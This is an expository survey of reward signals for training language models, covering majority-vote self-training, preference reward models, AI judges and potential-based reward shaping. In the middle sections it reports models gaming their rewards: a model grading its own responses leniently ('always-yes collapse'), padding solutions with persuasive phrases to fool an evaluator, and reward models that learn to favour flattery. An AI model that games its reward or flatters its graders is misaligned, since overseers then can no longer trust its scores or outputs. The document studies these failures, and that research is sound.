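Suppose a model gives the right answer in 20 of 100 responses, one particular wrong answer in 30, and a different wrong answer in each of the other 50. A vote that rewards the most common answer wrongly gives the 30 a reward of 1 and the 20 a reward of 0. The other 50 correctly get 0, so half of the rewards are correct. But the group-relative advantage is +1.53 for the popular wrong answer and −0.65 for every other answer, including the right one, which would have had an advantage of +2 with an answer key. Youden's index is negative here because the vote rewards 37.5% of the wrong answers and none of the right ones.

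Repeating the vote makes this worse. If each round doubles the odds of the majority answer, its share rises from 30% to 46%, 63% and then 77%, while the right answer's share falls from 20% to 15%, 11% and 6%. Researchers call this confirmation bias. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the majority answer stays the same and every update makes it more likely, its probability converges to 1, whether or not it is right.

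Taking more samples doesn't help, because the right answer in the example wins the vote by luck about one time in nine with 64 responses and almost never with 640. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate this sampling luck from the bias of a model whose most likely answer is wrong. They focus on reducing the harm from sampling luck, because the bias generally can't be identified without outside supervision. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the share of questions with a wrong majority rises sharply with difficulty, so the problem is most common where help would be most useful.

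### How one question can correct another

On the AMC problems, single responses from the trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B were over 20 points more accurate than the untrained model's majority vote over 16 responses. If training had only reinforced the initial majority answer to each question, the model could not have done better than its initial vote.

The convergence proof considers each question alone, but every update changes parameters that all the questions share, so training on one question can change the model's answer to another. He et al. ran experiments that rewarded confidence instead of agreement. When they trained a model on each of 25 problems separately, its preferred answer switched between right and wrong in only 3 cases. But when they trained it on a set of problems where the reward mostly favoured wrong answers, it went from wrong to right on two problems outside that set.

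Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, found that at practical batch sizes, a question's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output for that question. In the first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong for 76 questions. By their estimate, the update from the whole batch still made correct answers more likely on 82% of those questions.

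Their explanation is that a wrong majority on one question has little in common with a wrong majority on another, so the errors cancel while the useful part of the signal adds up. They tested this by corrupting correct rewards in two ways. Flipping 20% of them at random left the expected direction of the update unchanged. Flipping the same share by a common rule, which hit the longest correct responses and the shortest wrong ones, reduced the cosine similarity with the true update from 1 to 0.29. (A cosine of 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.)

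So in a large and varied batch, a question like the 20/30/50 example may do little harm, and the other questions may even correct it. This is reassuring for ordinary training but less so for the AIME result, because Wilson and colleagues expect errors to accumulate when training repeats the same questions, and Zuo and colleagues went through the same 30 problems 80 times.

### Evidence other than frequency

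Later methods try to reward right answers even when they are in the minority. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) weight each vote by the model's confidence in the reasoning steps behind it. If the right responses in the 20/30/50 example have an average weight of 0.9 and the popular wrong ones 0.5, the right answer wins 18 to 15. Their method, SCOPE, also divides the responses into subgroups with separate pseudo-labels, so a single vote no longer decides every reward. The weighting does harm if the model is more confident in its mistakes.

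In a different paper also called *Beyond Majority Voting*, Wu, Tan and colleagues ignore how many votes each answer gets. Their method, SR-TTRL, takes one response for each distinct answer, summarises its reasoning and asks the model to pick the most plausible candidate as the pseudo-label. An answer with 20% of the samples is then treated the same as one with 30%. But rare answers are treated the same way too, so the method relies on the model being better at judging answers than at solving problems.

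Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, compute a reward without a pseudo-label. Their method, RLME, prompts an evaluator model with the question, the response and "Is the answer correct?" The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the evaluator assigns to "Yes". The evaluator can be the model being trained.

*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) addresses instructions that a response can partly satisfy. A separate model turns each prompt into a checklist, and the reward depends on the fraction of items the response satisfies. If a prompt asks for three bullet points, a mention of Paris and no use of the word "travel", a response that meets two of the three requirements can earn partial credit. In the self-verifying version, the model being trained grades its own responses against the checklist.

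| Method | Evidence | One reported result |
|---|---|---|
| TTRL | How often each answer occurs | AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B: 12.9% to 40.2% |
| SCOPE | Votes weighted by step-wise confidence | AIME 2025: relative improvement of 13.1% |
| SR-TTRL | The model's own comparison of candidate solutions | AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B: 29.1% to 55.8%, which is 9.1 points above TTRL |
| RLME | Probability of "Yes" to a question about the answer | GSM8K, Qwen3-4B-Base: about 30% to over 90% |
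| Soft-SVeRL | The model's own marks on a checklist | IFEval (instruction following), Command R7B: 73.9% to 77.0%, with some labelled examples |

The models and benchmarks differ too much to rank the methods by these figures. The Soft-SVeRL result also isn't label-free, because the researchers trained the model to mark responses using examples with known labels. They also penalised it for approving items too readily. Without these safeguards, its score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps. The same parameters write and mark the responses, so the model can raise its reward by marking more leniently. Dash and colleagues call the result "always-yes collapse".

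Using a frozen copy of the starting model as the grader avoids that problem, but training on its grades didn't help either. The model scored 73.8%, no better than at the start. With a stronger, separate model as the grader, it reached 82.4%. On this task, the improvement came from information that the model couldn't supply itself.

Some methods train a verifier on the majority answers, then use it to help choose the pseudo-labels. *TRUER* (2026) points out that wrong majority answers can also corrupt the verifier's training.

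### Collapse under long training

Confirmation bias fixes a wrong answer to one question. Long training can also lead a model to give the same answer to every question.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with majority-vote rewards on three sets of maths problems and tested it on other problems. On two of the sets, peak accuracy roughly matched that of training with an answer key. On the third, DAPO, a harder set of about 17,000 problems, accuracy at first rose as fast as with an answer key, but it peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed as the reward rose sharply. By then the model was writing essentially random text followed by nearly the same final answer to every question. Giving the same answer every time maximizes the reward, because the reward measures only agreement. *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes a model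 that gave "0" as its final answer even when its reasoning was correct.

Better training settings seem to delay the collapse but not prevent it. He et al. varied the temperature, batch size, number of responses and penalty for drifting from the reference model. Nearly every run eventually deteriorated, and even runs with the most stable settings collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

Collapse is less likely on small test sets. Shafayat and colleagues saw none when they trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. Once all the responses to a question agree, that question provides no further training signal. They suspect that a large dataset keeps supplying questions on which the responses still differ, so training never stops pushing the model towards giving the same answer to every question. Stable test-time training on a few dozen problems is therefore weak evidence that self-training on thousands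 will be stable.

Several remedies work at least partly. Shafayat and colleagues could stop training near peak accuracy by checking the model on a labelled 1% of DAPO. Training on only the easiest third of the problems greatly delayed the collapse. Taking all the pseudo-labels from the original model instead of the current one also greatly delayed it, and accuracy was similar to that of ordinary self-training. Wilson and colleagues found that such fixed labels delivered far less of the true update than fresh ones, but they measured gradients and not final accuracy, so both findings could hold.

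*Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) excludes the tokens of the final answer from the update, so the reward can change only the reasoning before it. It also replaces the all-or-nothing reward with each answer's share of the vote. In the 20/30/50 example, the right answer would earn 0.2 against an average of 0.135, so its advantage would be positive, but the popular wrong answer's would still be larger. Across nine benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 43.3% with the full method, 41.4% with majority voting at its best checkpoint and 43.9% with an answer key.

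Rewards based on an evaluator's opinion also fail under long training. In the RLME experiments, accuracy eventually dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. The model had begun to pad its solutions with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Averaging the verdicts of four different evaluators didn't prevent the collapse. Showing the evaluator the true answer for 1% of the questions prevented it, with only a slight loss of accuracy.

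### Gains from random rewards

Some of the gains from self-training may have little to do with the votes. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points. In the same experiments, accuracy rose by 24.1 points with rewards for matching a wrong answer, 27.1 with majority-vote rewards, and 29.1 with rewards for correct answers.

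This is surprising, because random rewards contain no information about correctness and their effects on the policy gradient should average out to zero. Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to *clipping*, a rule in GRPO that removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set proportion in one update. With a limit of 20%, a token at 10% probability hits the limit at 12%, but a token at 90% can never reach its limit of 108%. Clipping therefore biases training towards whatever the model already tends to do. This model already tended to write code as part of its reasoning, without running it, and the share of responses that did so rose from 65% to over 90% with uninformative rewards.

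Other researchers suspect that the model was trained on the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that this probably happened with Qwen2.5 on MATH-500, AMC and AIME, so its results on them may be unreliable. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The gains from random rewards largely vanished on AIME 2025, which is newer than the model. A third view is that strong models can benefit from random rewards even without such contamination, and the dispute is still open.

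The main results of test-time reinforcement learning come from the same model and some of the same benchmarks. Zuo and colleagues mainly compared each trained model with its untrained version, which doesn't separate the effect of the votes from the effect of training on any reward at all. Subtracting 21.4 points from their 36.7-point gain on MATH-500 would be wrong because the two studies trained differently. A run with random rewards on the same questions would be a fairer control. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses such runs to measure how much a model can improve without any feedback on correctness.

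Other signs suggest that part of the gain isn't better mathematics. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 26% of the easiest MATH-500 problems but 36% of the medium ones. Training cut its average response (limited to 3,072 tokens) on the easiest problems from 2,339 tokens to 624. A model that does worse on easier problems probably has trouble finishing its answers or formatting them correctly, and many kinds of reward could fix that.

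The Llama results are better evidence that the votes themselves help. Shao and colleagues found that random rewards often fail to improve Llama models, whereas majority voting raised Llama-3.1-8B by 15 points on MATH-500 and 9 on AMC. These gains may not last with longer training. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), majority-vote training eventually failed for every model except Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which belongs to a model family that improves a lot even with random rewards.

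Even when majority-vote training helps, much of the gain is in consistency. Wilson and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B-Base on MATH-500 after 20 steps of training on other problems. Majority-vote training raised the accuracy of a single response by 23.7 points, close to the 26.2 points from training with an answer key. But it raised the accuracy of a vote over 64 responses by only 2.6 points, compared with 9.9 points from training with the answer key. The model had mostly learned to give in one attempt the answers it could already reach by voting.

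## Reward models trained on preferences

Majority voting only works when answers can match. Two good summaries of the same article will almost never be identical, and neither is simply right or wrong, but people can usually say which they prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) builds a reward from these judgements. Developers collect comparisons, fit a reward model to them, and train the policy to score higher without moving too far from its starting model.

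The method goes back to Christiano and colleagues' experiments with robots and Atari games. By 2022, OpenAI was using it to train InstructGPT, and Anthropic was using it to train its early assistants. For these language models, people compared written responses instead of video clips.

### From comparisons to scores

A labeller reads a prompt and two responses and says which is better, often on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". According to Lambert's *Preference Data*, developers usually reduce this rating to a binary label, *chosen* or *rejected*, before training. The label is only relative, so the chosen response may still be wrong. Collecting the data is expensive. Lambert gives the example of a smaller contract with a labelling company, which costs about $500,000.

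The scorer is usually a language model with one extra layer, which turns the model's internal state at the last token into a single number, r(x, y), for prompt x and response y. The Bradley–Terry model converts the gap between two scores into a probability of preference:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

If one response scores 2.5 and the other 1.5, the gap is 1 and the model predicts that labellers will choose the first 73% of the time. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

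Training minimises the negative log of the probability given to the labeller's actual choice:

L = −log σ(r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected))

When the gap between two responses' scores is 1, the loss is 0.31 if the labeller chose the higher-scoring response and 1.31 if not. The second case also changes the scores more, because the size of the loss gradient with respect to the gap is one minus the predicted probability of the labeller's choice (0.73 instead of 0.27). If 80% of labellers prefer A to B, the gradients cancel on average when σ(gap) = 0.8, so the fitted gap is the log-odds of that win rate, log(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the loss, because the gaps stay the same.

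Lambert's *Reward Modeling* describes some variations in how reward models are trained. InstructGPT's labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and nine responses yield 36 pairs. Shuffling those pairs into the dataset separately made the reward model overfit, so the developers kept each prompt's pairs together in one update. Meta's Llama 2 team added a margin to the loss so that strong preferences would produce larger gaps between scores, but the Llama 3 team dropped it because the benefit had shrunk.

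### Optimising the policy against the score

The policy π then trains to maximise

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π_ref is the starting model. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they separate. The penalty strength β sets how much score the policy must gain to justify a given amount of drift.

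If the policy could take any distribution over responses, this objective would have an exact solution. For a single prompt, write out the average:

J(π) = Σ π(y) [r(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y))]

Since r(y) = β log e^(r(y)/β), the score can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / (π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β)) )

The denominator is not a probability distribution, because it doesn't add up to one. Dividing it by its own sum, Z = Σ π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β), produces one:

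π*(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective then becomes

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The policy affects only the last term. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best policy is π*. (Direct preference optimisation uses this formula to train a policy on comparisons without a separate scorer.)

Suppose the starting model gives response A 20% of the time and response B 80% of the time, and A scores 1.39 higher. With β = 1, this gap multiplies the odds of A by e^1.39 ≈ 4, so the odds go from 1:4 to 1:1.

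| Penalty strength β | Share of A at the optimum |
|---|---|
| 10 | 22% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 80% |
| 0.1 | over 99.99% |

A strong penalty leaves the model almost unchanged, and a weak one gives nearly all the probability to the highest-scoring response. A response that the starting model would never produce keeps a probability of zero, whatever its score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, warn that a weak penalty also magnifies small errors in the score. At β = 0.05, a score difference of 1 between two responses multiplies the odds in favor of the higher-scoring one by about 485 million at the optimum, although a training run of limited length won't reach that optimum.

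### A single utility behind the choices

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that each response has a hidden number, its *utility*, and that labellers tend to choose the response with the higher utility. It therefore can't represent preferences that form a cycle. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in two thirds of comparisons. Under the model, each of these win rates implies a utility gap of log 2, or about 0.69. The three gaps around the cycle must add up to zero, but these add up to 2.08. The best fit gives all three responses the same utility and predicts 50% for every pair.

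This can happen even when every labeller is consistent. Three labellers who rank the responses ABC, BCA and CAB produce exactly these win rates. In a simulation reported in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025), about 6% of random mixtures of the six possible rankings of three responses were cyclic. Random mixtures may not resemble real labellers, though, and real prompts have far more than three possible responses. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out that one person's choices can also form a cycle if different qualities decide different comparisons.

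A reward model can still be useful when no utility function fits the preferences perfectly. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that the fitted model converges to the Bradley–Terry model closest to the real preferences, as measured by KL divergence averaged over the pairs in the data. In their test with artificial preferences and 131,072 comparisons, the average error in the predicted probabilities was 2.8 percentage points when a utility function fit perfectly and 6.6 points when none did.

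A more detailed scorer doesn't necessarily reduce error. Dong and colleagues show that a scorer that treats two responses as the same can't represent any disagreement about them. A finer representation therefore captures more real differences, but it also exposes more cycles in the preferences. On three real preference datasets, total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

### A fixed noise curve

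The S-shaped curve σ comes from an assumption about labellers' errors. Bradley–Terry treats a labeller's impression of each response as its utility plus a random error from the bell-like Gumbel distribution. The difference between two such errors follows the logistic curve. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that Bradley–Terry also fixes the spread of this noise at 1. The same curve therefore applies to careful and careless labellers, and to easy and hard comparisons.

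Suppose labellers click at random in 10% of comparisons. A terrible response then still wins 5% of the time against a good one. If the data contain only that pair, the fitted reward gap can't exceed log(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94, however bad the terrible response is.

The ranking can be correct despite such an error. Halpern and colleagues present a theorem that a scorer with unlimited comparisons, completely free to score each response separately, ranks responses by their *Borda score*. This is a response's average win rate against the other responses in the data. The Borda ranking is correct even when the curve is wrong, provided that all labellers share one utility and a higher utility always means a higher chance of winning. But the gaps between scores will be wrong, and the optimal policy depends on them through e^(r/β).

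The ranking can also fail if choices depend on more than a difference in utility. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs a case with two kinds of responses, where a bias measure computed directly from the preferences favours one kind but the fitted scores favour the other on average. Real labellers also have known biases, and Lambert lists three: they give too much weight to a response's opening words, prefer longer answers, and favour flattery. If these biases are consistent, the scorer learns them as part of the utility.

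*Sign-SZPO* (2025) proposes an algorithm that doesn't need to know the curve, and warns that assuming the wrong one could cause a "non-negligible" loss of performance. Lambert considers the logistic form a useful approximation that often works well. Neither measures how far real labellers depart from the curve, so it is hard to judge how much harm this assumption does in practice.

### Interchangeable labellers

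Developers usually pool the labels of many people and treat disagreement as random error around one shared utility. The evidence against this assumption is strong. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two datasets that kept each labeller's judgements. Labellers disagreed about the better response in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, even after the researchers excluded pairs with only ties or slight preferences. Over 75% of the disagreements involved things on which labellers can differ without making a mistake, such as the length or complexity of a response, or the meaning of an ambiguous prompt.

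The choice of labellers also matters. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each MultiPref pair. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, examined the 2,885 pairs on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts agreed with each other. The crowdworkers and experts still chose opposite winners for 9.2% of these pairs. These were the easier pairs, since the two experts gave different verdicts on half of the whole dataset.

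Some of this cancels out when the labels are averaged into win rates. Jha found that the experts' labels and the crowd's labels produced the same ranking of the six language models in the dataset. But Jha estimates that, with ten models whose win rates were similarly spread, changing the labellers would alter the ranking 86% of the time. A reward model trains on individual pairs, so a change of labellers probably affects it more than it affects a ranking of six averages, although Jha didn't train one to test this.

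When labellers are evenly split between two responses, a reward model should give each about a 50% chance of being preferred. The Bradley–Terry reward models that Zhang and colleagues trained instead favoured one response about as strongly when labellers were divided as when they agreed. This happened even when the researchers trained on every individual label instead of the majority's choice. Reward models that predict a range of rewards were better at recognising pairs that divided labellers.

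Pooling labellers' preferences also acts as a voting rule. Suppose 60% of labellers rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A wins 60% of its comparisons with each rival. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%, so the fitted scorer ranks B first even though most people like A best. If C is missing from the data, A comes first. Halpern and colleagues note that this rule favours compromises that few people strongly dislike, which some developers may want. But it also makes a response's score depend on which other responses are in the data, including near-copies of the same answer.

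Pooling comparisons from different users can also lower average satisfaction. Suppose 60% of users prefer A to B by 2 units of utility and 40% prefer B to A by 4 units. B is better on average, by 0.4 units. Under a logistic choice model, the first group chooses A 88% of the time and the second group chooses it 2% of the time, so A wins 54% of all comparisons and gets the higher score. Strong preferences lose influence because the logistic curve flattens, so doubling a gap from 2 to 4 units only raises the probability of choosing the preferred option from 88% to 98%.

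Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call the result the utility of a "mythical user". They prove that when each user supplies only one comparison, the data contain too little information for any method to avoid losing some average utility in the worst case. They also find that RLHF's worst case is much worse than that of Nash learning from human feedback, which optimises against the win rates directly instead of fitting one score.

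Outsiders can rarely check whose preferences a commercial model learned from. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), the developers of major models almost stopped reporting their labellers' backgrounds after 2022.

### Responses outside the data

The reward model is trained on a fixed set of comparisons, but the policy's responses keep changing during training, so Pan and colleagues say the reward model must extrapolate instead of interpolate. The comparisons also limit what the reward model can learn. For example, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that if every rejected response is obviously bad, the reward model may learn about format or refusals but not about subtle falsehoods.

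Small changes to responses can make a reward model less accurate. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) cites an experiment in which a reward model's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 65.7% when researchers replaced some words in the responses with random ones. Accuracy also depends on the training data. Pukdee and colleagues trained reward models on 10,000 preference pairs from each of four datasets and tested them all on the same pairs from one of the four, UltraFeedback. The model trained on UltraFeedback agreed with the test labels 82% of the time, and the others agreed 74% to 78% of the time. Two of the other datasets focused on safety, so their comparisons covered less of what the test required.

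A reward model's benchmark accuracy is a better guide to how well it selects responses than to how well it trains a policy. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested 113 reward models on picking the best of 16 responses from a fixed model. Benchmark accuracy correlated strongly with the results (0.87). The relationship mostly disappeared when they used 17 reward models to train policies with PPO. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies, as long as each came from the same model family as the policy and had trained on similar prompts. When either condition failed, performance dropped sharply, even for some of the top reward models on the benchmark. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) also found that reward models of similar accuracy could produce policies of quite different quality.

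To limit a reward model's errors on unfamiliar text, developers keep the policy close to the data the reward model was trained on. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reused prompts from that data because prompts unlike it often made training unstable or caused it to collapse. It also found that larger reward models handled unfamiliar responses better. Developers can also collect new comparisons as the policy changes, which Lambert notes Meta did in 14 stages for Llama 2.

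Some scorers do stay fairly accurate as the policy trains. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes a language-model judge that predicts the probability that an answer is correct. On 25,600 responses that a policy wrote during training, the judge's probabilities differed from the true accuracy, measured with an answer key, by 7.4 percentage points on average, compared with 14.1 for a standard version of the same judge. Its average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy. This is encouraging, but the judge was predicting correctness, not taste, and the policy was small (1.7 billion parameters). It seems that developers can improve generalisation with the right data and scorer, but can't take it for granted.

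### AI labellers and judges

Human labels are slow and costly to collect, so many developers ask a language model to compare the responses and train the reward model on its choices. The usual assumption that labels are noisy may then fail, because the language model often runs with its randomness turned off and always gives the same verdict on the same pair in the same order. If A beats B every time, the loss keeps falling as the gap between their scores grows. The size of the gap then depends on other comparisons and on when training stops, not on how much better A is.

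The remaining variation has little to do with quality. When Jha swapped the order of the two responses, three model judges reversed their preference on 24% to 45% of pairs. Presenting each pair in both orders helps with this. When only the output format changed, one judge gave the same preference on just 47% of pairs. Pan and colleagues also mention a bias towards text that the judge wrote.

Using a single judge seems to remove the need to pool labellers only because the data no longer show that users disagree. All three of Jha's judges agreed more with the crowd than with the experts, by 4 to 7 percentage points. Even one judge's choices may not fit a single utility function. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports that a model's forced choices can form cycles, and that a mixture of several consistent rankings predicts them better than a single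 ranking.

Other judges score each response directly, so they do not need Bradley–Terry or its noise curve. A rubric also replaces the hidden utility with a written list of criteria, on the assumption that the list captures what the designers want. Someone still has to choose and weight the criteria, and the judge must still cope with new kinds of responses. In a medical experiment in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the policy's rubric score rose to 72%, while its score on a separate, harder health benchmark peaked at 31.2% and then declined.

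### Is a reward model an estimator?

The estimators in earlier sections approximate a reward that is observable in principle, but preference data contain no measurement of the true reward, not even a noisy one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) likewise describes the reward model as learning to approximate human preferences rather than the unobserved true reward.

A scorer can do well on held-out comparisons and still reward answers its designers don't want. Suppose the designers want accurate answers, but 70% of labellers prefer an answer with an impressive, invented citation to a plain and accurate one. A perfectly fitted scorer rates the answer with the invented citation log(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85 higher. No scorer could predict new labels better, and more labels would only make the 0.85 more precise. The test can also understate how good a scorer is. If labellers split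 70–30 on every pair, even a perfect scorer agrees with only 70% of the labels. In the experiment by Pukdee and colleagues, the test labels came from another reward model, so the 82% figure measures agreement between two scorers.

A reward model trained on preferences is still an estimator by any ordinary statistical standard, because a choice between two responses is a noisy observation of the difference in their utility. The logistic curve describes the noise, as a confusion matrix does for a faulty sensor, and fitting the model means inferring the utilities from the choices. Gölz and colleagues point out that with enough comparisons from one user whose choices follow the curve, the fit recovers that user's utilities exactly, apart from an added constant.

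The reply is right about a single labeller, or a group with the same tastes, if the noise curve is correct and the data cover the responses in question. For a mixed group, the fit summarises win rates and may match nobody's utility. Even a perfect estimate of the labellers' utility estimates the true reward only if the designers want exactly what the labellers prefer. That assumption may be reasonable for a chatbot's tone, but it is much less reasonable for medical advice, where labellers can all make the same error and collecting more of their comparisons won't reveal it.

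An independent check, such as the answer key in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, could reveal how far a reward model is from the true reward. But developers who have such a check often train on it directly. *Nemotron-Cascade* removed maths and competitive programming from its preference stage because rule-based verifiers and tests were more reliable there. This left the reward model with the tasks where its distance from the true reward is hardest to measure.

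## Reward shaping and when it leaves the goal unchanged

Even when designers trust their reward, the extra rewards they add to speed up learning can change the task. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, the agent earned a reward whenever it got closer to the goal, but moving further off cost it nothing. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it earned reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and lost none on the rest. Similarly, a soccer robot given a bonus for touching the ball learned to stand beside it and vibrate.

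### The fault in numbers

Suppose the bicycle can be in one of four positions in a row, with the goal just past the fourth. Each step between neighbouring positions gives a reward of −1, the step into the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. Riding straight from the first position to the goal gives three rewards of −1 and then 100, for a total of 97. Each detour of one step forward and one step back lowers the total by 2.

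With a bonus of 3 for every forward step between positions, a step forward earns −1 + 3 = 2 and a step back still earns −1, so a detour earns +1. The straight ride is now worth 106, a ride with one detour 107, and a ride with a hundred detours 206. The agent can always earn more by making another detour before finishing, however many it has already made.

The bonus rewards progress but doesn't penalize the agent for losing it. The fix is to assign potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 to the four positions and 9 to the goal, then make the bonus equal to the change in potential. A step forward still earns 2, but a step back now earns −1 − 3 = −4. A detour loses 2 points, as it did before shaping. The straight ride now earns 106 points, 9 more than before, and every other route to the goal also gains 9, so the ranking of routes is unchanged.

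### The theorem and its proof

With a discount factor γ, the potential-based bonus for moving from state s to state s′ is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The γ makes the bonuses around a loop cancel. With γ = 0.9, a step from potential 0 to potential 3 earns a bonus of 2.7, and the step back earns −3. The second bonus comes one step later, so it is discounted to −2.7, and the two add up to zero. If the bonus were the plain difference in potential, the loop would earn 3 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.3, and the agent could keep collecting that by repeating the loop.

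Ng, Harada and Russell prove in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that, for any potential-based shaping term F, a policy is optimal for the shaped reward R + F exactly when it is optimal for the original reward R. This holds even if the potential is badly chosen.

The proof starts from the Bellman equation. It states that the value of an action, if the agent acts optimally afterwards, is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action:

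Q*(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γ maxₐ′ Q*(s′, a′) ]

Here E averages over the possible next states. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the average:

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ maxₐ′ (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′)) ]

The two middle terms are the bonus F. Writing Q̂(s, a) for Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) gives

Q̂(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + F(s, s′) + γ maxₐ′ Q̂(s′, a′) ]

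This is the Bellman equation for the shaped reward, and with γ below 1 it has only one solution. So Q̂ is the optimal Q-function of the shaped task. It differs from the original by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state, so the best action doesn't change.

Shaping also subtracts Φ(s) from the value of any fixed policy in state s. A policy that falls 5 points short of the best one therefore still falls 5 points short, and near-optimal policies stay near-optimal. For the same reason, nobody can tell from optimal behaviour alone whether the reward includes a potential-based term.

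### In what sense the form is necessary

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also contains a converse. Any other change to the reward, except multiplying it by a positive number, may lead to a suboptimal policy unless the designer makes further assumptions about the task.

Some bonuses that don't come from a potential are also harmless. Suppose the bicycle's bonus is 1.5 for each forward step, with no deduction for going back. A detour then earns 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so the straight ride is still best. This depends on the penalty of 1 for each step. If the penalty were 0.5, a detour would earn 1 − 0.5 = +0.5 and the agent would go back and forth again. A designer can use such a bonus safely if they know the step penalties, but otherwise has to rely on a potential.

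The reason is easiest to see without discounting. If a bonus doesn't come from a potential, its total differs between some pair of routes with the same start and end. Suppose the true reward favours the route with the smaller bonus, but by less than that difference. Adding the bonus then makes the other route score higher. More changes to the reward are safe when the task is known, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises the full set for each task.

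### The best potential

The most helpful potential is the optimal value function. In the bicycle example, the best totals from the four positions are 97, 98, 99 and 100, and the value at the goal is 0. With these values as potentials, a step forward from the first position earns −1 + 98 − 97 = 0, and the final step earns 100 + 0 − 100 = 0. A step back from the second position earns −1 + 97 − 98 = −2. The best action in each position earns 0 and any other action earns less, so the agent no longer has to look ahead.

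Of course, a designer who knew the optimal values wouldn't need to train anything. The practical aim is a rough estimate of them. Ng and colleagues tested the idea on a square grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners. Each step cost 1. A move went in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise, so an agent heading for the goal gained about 0.8 squares per step. From d squares away it would need roughly d / 0.8 steps, which suggests the potential

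Φ₀(s) = −d / 0.8

The potential Φ₀ is −10 eight squares from the goal. The researchers also tried 0.5Φ₀, a deliberately poor estimate. Learning was faster with either potential than without shaping, and fastest with Φ₀.

In a harder version, the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The potential was −t × (5 − n − 0.5) / 5, where n is the number of flags collected and t is an estimate of the steps needed to reach the goal directly. If t is 50, the potential starts at −45 and rises by 10 with each flag. To define this potential, the designer needs only a list of subgoals and an estimate of t.

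### A potential is a first guess

The theorem concerns the optimal policy. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows how a potential affects the learning process. The proof uses Q-learning, in which the agent keeps a table of Q-values. After each step with reward r, the agent moves Q(s, a) a fraction α of the way towards r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′).

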